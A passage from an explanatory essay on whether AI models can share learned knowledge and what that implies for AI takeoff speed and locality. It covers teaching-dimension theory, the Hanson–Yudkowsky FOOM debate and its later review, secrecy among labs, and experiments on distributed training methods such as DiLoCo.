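The premise about effort is true of people, but copies of a model don't each have to repeat the effort. If a million employees need a 100-hour course, they must spend 100 million hours in total, because each has to integrate the material separately. A developer can train one model on the course and copy the result a million times. Even if the training took a thousand times as much effort as one person's course, the effort per copy would be a thousandth of what each employee spends. The objection is stronger for lessons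 that only one recipient needs, or that go out of date before a developer can finish the training.

Hanson uses his evolutionary argument to support the claim that no architecture will soon do much better than the brain. He called the social origin of primate brains "a plausible theory" and gave no evidence for it. Even if the theory is correct, it supports a weaker claim than his. Evolution could improve what people said and how listeners interpreted it, but people still had to communicate through sounds and gestures. No ancestor could pass on a copy of its neural connections, so natural selection could not improve that method. Human communication also evolved among individuals who competed as well as cooperated, and who sometimes benefited from hiding what they knew. The argument does give some reason to think that language is already a good way for different minds to communicate through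 a narrow channel. If so, an AI would probably need a different channel, not just better wording, to communicate much better than people.

His hope for symbolic AI has fared poorly. The systems that now exchange knowledge in fluent human language are neural networks, a kind of design Atkins thought unsuitable. Their stored knowledge is as entangled as she expected, but they can still put much of it into words.

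The tension that Hanson and Atkins ended on also applies to copying AI models. Copies of one model share as much knowledge as possible, so they can easily exchange what they learn, but they differ little from one another. Developers who train more varied models may get more ideas from them but will find it harder to combine what those models learn.

### A teacher who knows the learner

How hard it is for different minds to communicate is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a port cancels the night ferry whenever the wind reaches 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner knows that there is a threshold but not where it is. Each example gives the wind on one night and whether the port cancelled the ferry, and winds are spread evenly over the scale. The learner aims to be wrong on at most 1 per cent of future nights, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

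A learner that receives random examples can put its threshold at the lowest wind at which it has seen a cancellation. Its error will exceed 1 per cent only if no example falls between 0.62 and 0.63. Each example has a 99 per cent chance of missing this range, so n examples all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent when n exceeds ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so the learner needs 299 examples.

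If the learner can choose its questions, it can halve the remaining range with each one. It asks about a wind of 0.5, finds that the ferry sails, and then asks about 0.75. After seven questions the range is 1/128 of the scale, which is less than 1 per cent, so the learner is certain to meet the target.

A teacher who knows the threshold and knows that the learner considers only thresholds needs two examples, a night when the ferry sailed at 0.615 and a night when the port cancelled it at 0.625. Every threshold that fits both examples is within 0.005 of the right one. Under the rule described above, the learner settles on 0.625 and is wrong on half a per cent of nights. If the teacher also knows that the learner uses this rule, a single cancellation at 0.62 is enough.

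Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, used the same kind of problem to compare the three situations. The error falls roughly as 1/n with random examples and as 1/2ⁿ when the learner chooses its questions, while a teacher needs only two examples. Those two examples fix the threshold only approximately, because infinitely many other thresholds fit in any gap between them. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes that in some simple infinite classes of rules, no finite set of examples identifies any rule exactly.

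The teacher's advantage depends on knowing which rules the learner considers. Suppose the learner also considers rules under which the port cancels only within a band of wind strengths, and always chooses the narrowest band that fits. After the teacher's two examples, it will conclude that the port cancels only at 0.625, and will be wrong on about 38 per cent of nights. The teacher can correct this with a third example, a cancellation at 1.0, but only if it knows that the learner is wrong.

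| Who chooses the examples | Rules the learner considers | Examples needed for 1 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | Thresholds | 299, with 95 per cent confidence |
| The learner | Thresholds | 7 |
| The teacher | Thresholds | 2 |
| The teacher | Single bands | 3 |
| The teacher | One or two bands | roughly 100 |
| The teacher | Any set of wind strengths | no finite number is enough |

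With two bands allowed, the learner might suppose there is a second band, or a gap, anywhere the teacher hasn't shown an example. To rule this out, the teacher has to place examples about every hundredth of the way along the scale. If the learner considers every possible set of wind strengths, any strength the teacher leaves out could be in the set or outside it.

The 299 random examples are less efficient but less fragile. A learner that chose the narrowest band around the cancellations among them would be wrong on only about 0.7 per cent of nights on average, even though nobody had planned for it to consider bands. The teacher's two examples were enough only because the learner already knew that wind mattered and that the rule was a threshold. Real examples also differ in many ways at once. If the ferry sailed at 0.615 on a Monday and the port cancelled it at 0.625 on a Tuesday, a learner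 that also considered days of the week might conclude that there was no Tuesday service. This is a small example of Hanson's point about context. The message can be very short if the two sides share the context, but otherwise the teacher has to supply it.

### The theory of teaching

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave this dependence a precise form. They call a yes-or-no rule a concept, and the set of rules that the learner considers a concept class, C. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

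TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

The definition assumes that the learner chooses only rules that fit every example, that the true rule is in the learner's class of rules, and that the learner must identify the true rule exactly.

For a rule that requires each of d whole-number measurements to fall within a range, the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d. If a ferry sails only when wind and tide are both within certain limits, six examples are enough to teach the rule. Two show opposite extremes of the permitted conditions, and four show conditions just beyond each limit. With ten measurements, 22 examples are enough. The number grows slowly because the learner already knows which measurements matter and that each has one continuous permitted range.

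Other classes are much harder to teach, even when they look simple. Suppose a ferry has either one of 100 possible faults or no fault, which gives 101 rules. One example is enough to teach that a particular fault is present. Teaching that there is no fault takes 100 examples, because the teacher has to rule out each fault separately. Goldman and Kearns prove that, in every class as hard to teach as this one, removing one rule reduces the teaching dimension to 1. In this case the rule to remove is "no fault", so one example is enough if the learner already knows that the ferry has a fault.

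Goldman and Kearns compare this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The class of faults has a VC dimension of only 1, because no rule in it labels two faults as both present. They also give classes in which one well-chosen example identifies any given rule, even though the VC dimension is as large as it can be for a class of that size. A helpful teacher can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a lot or very little, depending on which other rules the learner considers possible.

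A sender also has to find the right examples. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is to cover a set with as few smaller sets as possible. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it, but a simple step-by-step method finds a sequence at most a logarithmic factor longer than the shortest one. The search for examples is a mathematical counterpart of the effort that Hanson thought people need before they can explain what they have learned.

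These results exclude collusion, in which a teacher and learner agree on a code and use it to name the rule. Goldman and Kearns exclude it by requiring the examples to work for any learner that fits them. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) says that such a ban should prevent a teacher from encoding a direct representation of the target, such as a neural network, in the examples. The theory therefore forbids copying a model's weights. The theory's lower limits apply to teaching by example, as in some forms of distillation, but not to direct transfer.

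Later models allow more cooperation without permitting an arbitrary code. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) defines no-clash teaching, in which the teacher assigns a set of examples to each rule so that no two rules clash. Two rules clash if each fits the examples assigned to the other. In the fault problem, the teacher can show the fault if there is one and show nothing if there isn't. The most examples the teacher ever needs falls from 100 to one, but the learner has to know that there is no fault when this teacher shows nothing.

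*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026), a March preprint, claims to prove that no-clash teaching never needs more examples than the VC dimension. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), an October preprint, still presents this as a question, so it may be too early to rely on the proof. If the proof is correct, a teacher and learner who understand each other this well can avoid the extreme numbers of examples needed in the original model.

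### Communicating without a shared language

In all of these models, the teacher and learner agree on what an example is and what its label means. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan's *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007) considers what happens without this agreement. In the paper, Bob, a computer with limited time, wants answers to hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether his machine has a virus. Alice can answer them, but she and Bob have no language in common.

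Bob tests each possible interpretation of Alice by asking for a proof that he can check, and discards the interpretation if the proof fails. Juba and Sudan prove that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Alice must be powerful enough to answer, and she must be helpful, which means that some listener could use her answers whatever the two had already said to each other. For problems outside PSPACE, every Bob will fail with some helpful Alice, because he has no reliable way to check his interpretation.

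This contradicts any claim that alien minds cannot communicate, but the method is very slow. Bob's running time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest set of instructions for interpreting Alice. There are 1,024 possible sets of instructions that are 10 bits long, and about 10³⁰ that are 100 bits long. Juba and Sudan show that some such slowdown is unavoidable in their model, under a standard assumption about the limits of fast computation. If a trusted third party who knows both languages supplies the instructions, Bob no longer needs the exponential search. The small network that Fu, Min and colleagues trained to translate one model's cache for another has much the same role as this third party.

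Later work extended the result to other goals. Juba and Sudan (2009) argue in *Universal Semantic Communication II* that communication without a common language is feasible if the goals are "verifiable and compatible". In *A theory of goal-oriented communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2012) present a general framework in which the two sides can overcome an initial misunderstanding. The main requirement, which they call sensing, is that a participant can check whether it is making progress towards its goal.

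In the seminar abstract *A theory of goals*, Juba suggested that the lack of a common language adds no inherent difficulty in most cases of interest. This concerns whether communication is possible, so it doesn't answer Hanson's claim that communication takes effort. The 2007 result is also about getting answers, not learning a skill. Bob can find out whether his machine has a virus without learning how Alice detects one, so he has to ask her again about the next machine. Learning how Alice does it is harder, and usually matters more for takeoff.

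Unlike Alice and Bob, two language models from rival companies already know human languages, so they don't have to search through every possible meaning of a sentence. They can still misunderstand each other. *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan's overview of this research, attributes misunderstanding mainly to senders and receivers being unsure what the other knows or believes. A model that sends a message to its exact copy is in a much better position, because it can test the message on itself to predict how the copy will interpret it.

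### Explanations and access to weights

Teachers can also explain their examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, study extra information that a student receives during training but won't have later. For instance, a student learning to recognise cancer in biopsy images might also see a pathologist's written report on each training image, but must then classify new images without one.

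A learner could need far fewer training examples. If some available rule fits all the training examples perfectly, the guaranteed upper limit on the error falls roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples. If no rule fits perfectly, the limit falls only as 1/√ℓ. In Vapnik and Izmailov's illustration, reaching the same order of accuracy takes 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

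They then show how an ideal teacher could close the gap. With each example, this teacher supplies a slack, a number that measures how far the best available rule falls short on that example. In the ferry problem, the port might have cancelled one calm night's sailing because of an engine fault. Given the slack for that night, the student could treat it as an exception without having to work out which examples to discount. With the right slacks, the student's error falls at the faster rate even though no available rule fits every example.

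Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that real teachers don't know the slacks. Teachers can offer explanations from which the student tries to estimate the slacks, but the student then has to learn to interpret the explanations as well as solve the original problem. The theory ordinarily guarantees only the slower rate for this extra task. A teacher who chooses the right kind of explanation can do better, and Vapnik and Izmailov say that this ability separates good teachers from poor ones. Their results support the hope that explanations can replace many examples, but also Atkins's warning that the recipient has work to do.

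Direct access to a model's weights changes the problem again. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) analyses how to replace one model with another that behaves almost identically. Its definition of distillation is broader than training on a teacher's outputs, because the method can inspect the source model completely. The only unknown is which inputs the new model will face in use. The source belongs to one class of models, and its replacement must belong to a target class, such as smaller networks or decision trees.

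He proves that distillation needs no examples if there are finitely many possible inputs and the target class can match every source model arbitrarily closely. Under these conditions, every source model already belongs to the target class, so the method can output the source itself, which is a mathematical version of the reply from copying.

If the possible inputs can be arranged in an endless list, the method needs at most ln(1/δ) ÷ ε random inputs, rounded up, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 1 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, it needs at most 300. For any finite set of inputs, the target class contains a model that agrees with the source on all of them. The method draws 300 inputs, takes a finite set large enough to contain them, and outputs a model that matches the source on that set. With at least 95 per cent probability, no more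 than 1 per cent of the inputs the model receives will then fall outside the set.

The number is almost the same as for the threshold learner, because in both cases we are calculating how many random draws are enough to avoid missing something that happens 1 per cent of the time. But the threshold result relied on the learner considering only a very simple class of rules, whereas Boix-Adserà's limit is 300 however complicated the source is, even when nobody could learn the same behaviour from examples alone. The limit applies only to the number of inputs, and finding the matching model could still take an impractical amount of computing power.

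The guarantee also disappears if the target class can't reproduce the source. In the simplest case, the source always answers "no" and the only permitted replacement always answers "yes", so no amount of data will help. When the best available replacement is imperfect, the method may need very many inputs to find out which imperfect model is best. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which that number grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs. At an error margin of 1 per cent, his formula requires at least one random input for every four possible inputs. A small model that can't hold everything a large one has learned is in this position, because someone has to find out which parts are worth keeping.

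Boix-Adserà tests entanglement most directly on networks that have learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer. He assumes that each condition the tree uses can be read from the network's activations as a weighted sum. Under that assumption, and with every combination of yes-or-no inputs equally likely, his method recovers the whole tree in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. For learning such a tree from random examples, the best guarantee he cites is a time that grows faster than any polynomial. He also extracted trees from real networks he had trained to learn them. The knowledge in those networks was spread over many weights, but he could extract it cleanly because he knew what form it would take. Networks also learn many things that no small decision tree can represent, and Boix-Adserà leaves extracting those to future work.

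## Whether gains would spread between AI projects or stay in one

In 2000, people who expected an overnight takeoff thought that AIs would easily share what they learned, and Hanson replied that sharing is hard. By late 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, the roles had changed, and Yudkowsky, who believed in a sudden takeoff, said that sharing is hard. He reasoned that if one AI's improvements are of little use to other AIs, the first AI that learns to improve itself will leave the rest behind.

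Yudkowsky used "FOOM" to mean a rise, within weeks or hours, to an AI far smarter than anything else around, which is a takeoff both fast and local. He and Hanson also disagreed about how to predict such an event. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson (2008) advised testing new theories on familiar cases before trusting them about remote ones. Yudkowsky asked in reply how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only theories that had been testable before it.

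### Why Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead

On the same day, Yudkowsky published *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which describes the future he thought Hanson expected, though he admitted he might have misunderstood Hanson. In that future, many specialised AIs, each at least as good as a person in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. They improve together as an economy, and growth looks like compound interest with a shorter doubling time than today's.

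Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists would exist. He argued that a human ability is the end product of many parts of the brain that pass information to one another. An AI that could do biology research as people do would need so much of this machinery that it could learn other jobs too. He compared an AI with one human-like skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. If he was right, AIs would have less reason to trade with one another.

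Yudkowsky's main objection concerned "cognitive content", meaning what an AI has learned, in the processed form it uses. In 2008 a developer could get a database of chess games for a new program, but couldn't buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. It was easier to give the program standard examples and let it learn for itself. Yudkowsky had also seen how much designs varied at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought it would take an immense amount of work just to create a language in which two of those systems could exchange facts.

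A shared design would not be enough by itself to let two AIs exchange knowledge. Suppose two AIs run the same code, and each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. According to Yudkowsky, their thoughts are now "effectively written in a different language", because nothing made them store the concept in the same way. If both look at one apple at the same time, they can establish that they mean the same thing, and they could build up a common language from many such cases, but they would need a language designed specially for sharing knowledge.

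For neural networks, "the same code" could mean two things. If two developers run the same training program from different random weights, their models are trained independently and Yudkowsky's point holds. But if both AIs start as copies of one trained model and then learn separately, much of what each uses to recognise an apple may still be at the same positions in both, so the example is much less convincing.

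How hard it is to build a common language depends on how the two AIs' concepts correspond. Suppose that each AI represents what it sees as 2,560 numbers, and that every number in one AI is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the other. A translation then consists of 2,560 × 2,560 weights, or about 6.6 million. Each object that both AIs see supplies 2,560 equations, so the whole translation could easily be worked out from 2,560 sufficiently varied objects. A more complicated relation would take more examples, and if one AI lacked a concept that the other had, no number of examples would be enough.

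Yudkowsky extended the argument from knowledge to improvements in an AI's own code. He argued that an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. He accepted that abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform, would be easier to trade, but only a few algorithms had come into general use by 2008. An AI that could understand such an insight and build it into itself would also already be capable of AI research. A community of AIs could trade insights in this way only if they all reached that level before any of them took off.

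Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Developers might deliberately build a family of AIs on one code base so that they could trade what they learn, and in the long run superintelligent AIs would be less likely to find translation an obstacle. But he suspected that as AIs grew more sophisticated, sharing would get harder before it got easier, and that they might not get past this stage before takeoff. The first exception could cover every copy of a model inside a company, so his position is compatible with pooled learning inside one project, provided that its rivals can't benefit.

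Yudkowsky didn't think widespread sharing would make people safe. Even if AIs traded most of their improvements, these would be immensely harder to apply to an upload (a computer emulation of a human brain), because the brain wasn't designed to be upgraded. Biological humans could hardly use them at all. He compared humanity to a country that can't adopt any of the new technologies. A takeoff shared among many AI projects could therefore keep any one of them from dominating the others but still leave people far behind.

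### Hanson's answer from the history of technology

Three days later, Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that new technologies first appear in a very wide variety of forms and then converge on a design that looks obvious afterwards. For example, inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. The variety is greatest among technologies that people have only imagined. Once real products exist, people find out which designs work better, and the advantages of scale and compatibility make the popular ones hard to replace. Developers who keep to unusual standards tend to be marginalized.

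Hanson thought the conferences Yudkowsky had attended were a poor sample, because visionaries take incompatible approaches and researchers would often rather write papers than make real systems work together. He expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards and use one another's work.

Hanson also believed that AI would need a vast amount of content, which would give groups with common standards an advantage over loners who started from nothing. By "content" he meant anything that helps a mind attend to what matters, not only facts such as the capital of France. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of that. Hanson answered that babies inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that adults then direct their attention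 and tell them things.

Language models don't fully support either man's position. Developers train them largely on raw text and did not have to import Cyc's hand-written facts. But that text contains much of what people have written down, so the models still inherit human content.

Standards also help AI projects share designs more than they help them share learned content. Two railways with the same gauge can run each other's trains, but a shared design doesn't make the weights of two independently trained models correspond. Hanson's history of technology gives a good reason to expect developers to adopt similar designs, but a much weaker reason to expect their finished models to be able to exchange skills.

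In 2000 Hanson called the difficulty of communication intrinsic to every architecture, and in 2008 he expected AI developers to share their improvements. These positions are consistent if the difficulty depends on how much context the communicating parties share. An industry standard is an investment in shared context, like the common language of the academics he mentioned in 2000. His 2008 argument also requires only modest sharing, because groups that share need to beat loners, and they could do so even if sharing took AIs as much effort as it takes people. In both debates he expected progress to come from many places rather than from one small laboratory.

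The positions would conflict only if sharing became extremely easy. If standards allowed AIs to swap skills as people swap files, Hanson would have been wrong in 2000 to doubt that AIs would learn very differently from people. *Shared AI Wins* doesn't estimate how easy sharing would become, so it doesn't commit him to sharing becoming that easy.

### Fast and local are different questions

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about transfer between projects, while the case for pooled learning depends on transfer within one. Either kind of transfer could be easy while the other is hard. Copies of one company's model might pool their skills perfectly while its rivals learn nothing, or every company might read the same published research even though nobody can combine the skills of two trained models.

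| | Easy transfer between projects | Hard transfer between projects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy transfer inside a project | The fastest takeoff overall. Rivals soon benefit from each advance, so the leader's advantage is small unless growth is very fast compared with the delay in sharing. | A fast takeoff for the leader, whose advantage grows with each round of improvement. This is closest to what Yudkowsky expected. |
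| Hard transfer inside a project | A slower takeoff across many projects, like the growth of an economy. The leader's advantage is small. This is closest to what Hanson expected. | The slowest takeoff, because projects repeat one another's work. The leader's advantage grows slowly but can last, because rivals can't catch up by borrowing. |

A simple version of Burtsev's model of connected laboratories shows how sharing affects speed and locality. Two equally capable laboratories work in development cycles. Each gain leads, in the next cycle, to a further gain of *a* times its size in the same laboratory and *b* times its size in the other. If the leader gains L in one cycle and the follower gains F, their gains in the next are:

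L′ = aL + bF

F′ = aF + bL

Each cycle multiplies the combined gain by a + b and the gap between the two gains by a − b, as adding and subtracting the two lines shows. In the following table, *a* is 0.7 if transfer inside a project is hard and 1.2 if it is easy, and *b* is 0 or 0.4. The values 0.7 and 0.4 come from Burtsev's example, and the others are illustrations.

| Inside a project | Between projects | Factor for the combined gain | Factor for the gap |
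|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard | Easy | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Easy | Hard | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Easy | Easy | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose that transfer inside each laboratory is hard and the leader makes a gain of 10 units. Without sharing, its next three gains are 7, 4.9 and 3.4 units, and progress dies away. With sharing, the combined gain grows to 11, 12.1 and 13.3 units, while the gap shrinks to 3, 0.9 and 0.27. Sharing therefore makes takeoff both faster and less local. It has the same effect when transfer inside each laboratory is easy. Growth in the combined gain rises from 20 to 60 per cent a cycle, and the gap shrinks instead of growing.

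Easy transfer between machines isn't in itself a reason to expect one project to dominate. Anyone who argues that it is has to explain why knowledge would spread within that project but not to others.

Delay is one possible explanation, since the calculation assumes that each laboratory benefits from the other's work in the next cycle. If followers are always six months behind and capability doubles every two years, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2. If capability doubles every month, the same delay puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64. Comparing leading models with freely downloadable ones gives a rough idea of the delay today, but the same delay would produce a much larger lead in a fast takeoff.

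A leading project could also pull ahead because of its size, even while sharing everything, if one large project discovered more than several small ones with the same total resources.

### The 2023 score and the dispute over it

Fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, compared how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by later events. It covered five predictions that it considered relatively easy to judge. It found Yudkowsky right that Cyc was unpromising and that AI would come before brain emulations. It favored Hanson on the importance of computing power and on both predictions about transfer, one concerning cognitive content and the other concerning improvements.

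Developers had largely settled on neural networks and the Transformer architecture, and they reused one another's trained models. They could adapt a language model to handle images, and they routinely built new applications on the internal representations of existing networks such as BERT. They could also average the weights of two image generators fine-tuned from the same model and get a meaningful result. The author concluded that the systems were plainly not thinking in different languages. The author conceded that AIs were not yet trading content among themselves, but said that people were doing it for them all the time.

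The prediction about improvements seemed even clearer to the author, because a better Transformer would help with speech recognition, language and images. By 2011 Yudkowsky had noted that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, though he kept his overall position.

Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Yudkowsky had made the better prediction about cognitive content. One was surprised that anybody could favor Hanson on this point. This commenter wrote that a developer could train one language model on another's outputs, but that there seemed to be no way to improve a model's internal representations by giving it access to another's, and that weight averaging seemed peculiar to image generators. Another commenter observed that developers mostly retrained their systems without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky's view, but not Hanson's, would predict.

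Another commenter, cfoster0, corrected the claim about weight averaging, citing experiments in which averaging had also worked on language models, but only when the models shared starting weights and early training. The first commenter considered this requirement a huge obstacle because it ruled out most pairs of large language models. cfoster0 replied that the cost of transfer should be compared with the cost of repeating the original training, and that hobbyists were already transferring abilities from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of Meta's LLaMA by generating training data.

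In another exchange, a commenter considered two models, one that had seen fact X but not Y and one that had seen Y but not X, and doubted that anyone could easily give both models both facts by sharing their internal representations. Someone else proposed a more precise test, joining a model that knew only English to one that knew only Japanese, and asked whether the connection would need less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the two models. This second person expected it to need less than that, partly because researchers had joined image and language networks with only a weighted sum. The first commenter accepted that there might be some way to do it, but expected that a translator trained from scratch with the same small amount of computing power would work better.

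The review's author and a commenter also disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by source code. The author took it to mean designs such as the Transformer. The commenter thought the modern equivalent was a model's weights, because training searches for a program and the weights are the program it finds. On that reading, Yudkowsky was right that one language model learning to reason better would not improve another. His essay supports both interpretations. A new general algorithm that many minds could use sounds like a better design or training method. But he was writing about an AI that improves itself, and most of what a language model gains from further training is in its weights.

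Later reviewers of the post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* were still divided. One thought the author had misread some of the evidence. Another compared the debate to astrology, arguing that readers of real forecasts don't end up disputing whether they came true.

### Designs, trained parts and exchanged knowledge

That is too harsh on this particular prediction. Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish between sharing designs, reusing trained parts and exchanging knowledge between finished models.

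Hanson was right about shared designs. A team can read about a better arrangement of layers and use it in its next model, regardless of its current model's weights. Yudkowsky said that improvements would stay within the project that made them if AGI projects continued to have completely incompatible architectures. Developers have since adopted similar architectures, so his condition no longer holds.

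A rival that learns of a better design usually has to train a new model before it benefits. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts training time for a leading system at about three months. If the first AI to fully automate AI research also takes that long to train, simple models suggest that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months. That pace becomes much more plausible if training runs have already shortened to a month or less. Retraining delays the leader too, but a rival that hears of a new design just after starting a three-month run may have to abandon the run or wait until it ends. Forethought also points out that some improvements don't require retraining from scratch, including better use of computing power when a model runs and enhancements added after the main training. Rivals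 that learned how these worked could adopt them much sooner.

The evidence on whether developers reuse trained parts is mixed because developers differ. A small company that downloads an existing model starts with that model's trained weights and pays only for further training. The largest developers have more often trained new models from random weights, as the commenter who saw little reuse noticed. Even then, they may reuse earlier work through text, as the Qwen team did when it had older models write training material for Qwen3. Both kinds of reuse make takeoff less local, because followers don't have to repeat all the leader's work.

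Knowledge exchanged between finished models comes closest to the apple example. Language models from rival companies can exchange facts in English without any preparation, so Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about facts when he expected that creating a common language for two different AIs would be an immense task. His supporters had the better case in 2023 about skills held in weights, at least for independently trained models. One participant in the discussion was optimistic about the following two or three years, and Fu, Min and colleagues' method for translating caches appeared within that time, although it gives the receiving model no lasting skill.

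The lack of exchange in 2023 was only partly due to difficulty. The same participant suggested that developers had little to gain from joining language models because most of these models had learned from very similar text and contained much the same knowledge. Joining a language model to an image model was more useful, and developers put more effort into it.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade cognitive content, and that this made a local takeoff more likely. He predicted that it would be easier for each AI to take standard data and redo the learning itself, which is roughly what happened with the largest language models. But if several companies apply similar designs to similar data, their models will gain similar abilities without exchanging any cognitive content. A company's gains would stay local only if they came from something other companies lacked, such as a secret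 method, private data or far more computing power.

### Secrecy and ownership

A company can therefore keep its gains to itself even when sharing them would be technically simple. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says that many people who were worried about AI safety wanted to do all AI research in secret because one group's work was so useful to others. A leader that keeps its work secret moves from the left column of the two-by-two table to the right, even if the technology stays the same.

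Trained weights are the easiest thing to withhold, even though they are the easiest to copy. They fit in files that a company can keep on its own machines, and a rival can't reconstruct them from a description. A new design is harder to keep secret, because the people who worked on it remember it, and some will eventually work for somebody else. A model's outputs are exposed as soon as the company sells access to them. The company can forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but it then has to detect violations and enforce the ban. It could avoid the problem by using the model only internally, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

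Data ownership also restricts transfer within a project. For example, a business may let its AI supplier use its records only for the business's own private model.

Hanson expected sharing groups to beat loners, but a company can also read what its rivals publish and publish nothing itself. Suppose two laboratories each begin with a gain of 10 units, *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.4. If both share, each gains about 41 units in the third cycle. If one uses the other's work but keeps its own secret, it gains about 35 units in that cycle and the other gains about 17. Secrecy reduces the first laboratory's gain by roughly 16 per cent but leaves it twice as large as its rival's, which may appeal to a company that cares more about staying ahead than about how fast the field advances.

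## Experiments on copying and combining weights

Secrecy is no obstacle within a single company, and copying a whole model is easy. Sending Qwen3-8B's weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 seconds. The copy immediately has all the original's skills, including any that nobody has noticed.

Combining what two copies have learned since they separated is harder. How well it works depends mostly on how long they have been apart and whether they were learning the same thing.

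### Copies that stay in step

Developers already pool learning among copies of a model whenever they train a large one. In data-parallel training, the standard method, each copy computes a gradient from its own part of the batch, and every copy then updates its weights using the average of these gradients.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in two copies. The gradient for this weight is 0.4 on the first copy's text and −0.2 on the second's, so the average is 0.1. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, is 0.1, both copies lower the weight to 0.49. A single machine that processed all the text would have made the same change, apart from rounding, which is why Hinton could use this scheme as an example of nearly perfect sharing.

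Data-parallel training requires communication at every step. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model across several data centres. With this method, the data centres needed a link of about 105 gigabits a second to keep their processors busy even half the time.

### Copies that train apart for a while

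DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets copies train separately and combine what they have learned at intervals. Each round has five steps:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy trains on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, often 30, without contact with the others.
3. Each machine subtracts the starting weights from its copy's new weights to find the total change.
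4. The machines average these changes.
5. They add the average to the starting weights and give the result to every copy. They usually also apply momentum, which carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds.

After the first of the 30 steps, the copies no longer match. Each one computes its next gradient for a slightly different model, so the average differs from what a single machine would have learned. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the correct overall multiplier is 1. One copy might settle on weights of 2 and 0.5, and another on 0.5 and 2. Both copies are correct, but averaging their weights gives 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56. Synchronising more often gives the copies less time to drift towards different solutions.

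Charles and colleagues measured the damage by training models of many sizes with both methods, giving each method the same total amount of text. The table shows the models' final losses with 30 steps between exchanges. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A loss of 2.09 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 12 per cent.

| Model size | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
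|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not reported |

At 10 billion parameters, two copies that trained apart did slightly better than data-parallel training. But a single copy under DiLoCo also did better, with no other copy to learn from, so part of the gain comes from the periodic use of momentum. Comparing four copies with one, both under DiLoCo, isolates the effect of training apart, which raised the loss by about 2.1 per cent at 35 million parameters and about 0.5 per cent at 10 billion.

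Charles and colleagues also tried intervals of up to 300 steps. Longer intervals raised the loss, but by less in larger models. With a 300-step interval, the simulated 10-billion-parameter model needed a link of 0.5 gigabits a second, down from 105.

Adding copies raises the loss more than lengthening the interval between synchronisations does. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 178 million parameters with up to 128 copies. The loss was 2.869 with one copy, 2.950 with eight and 3.355 with 128, which is 16.5 per cent higher than with data-parallel training. With eight copies, lengthening the interval from 30 steps to 240 raised the loss only from 2.950 to 3.008.

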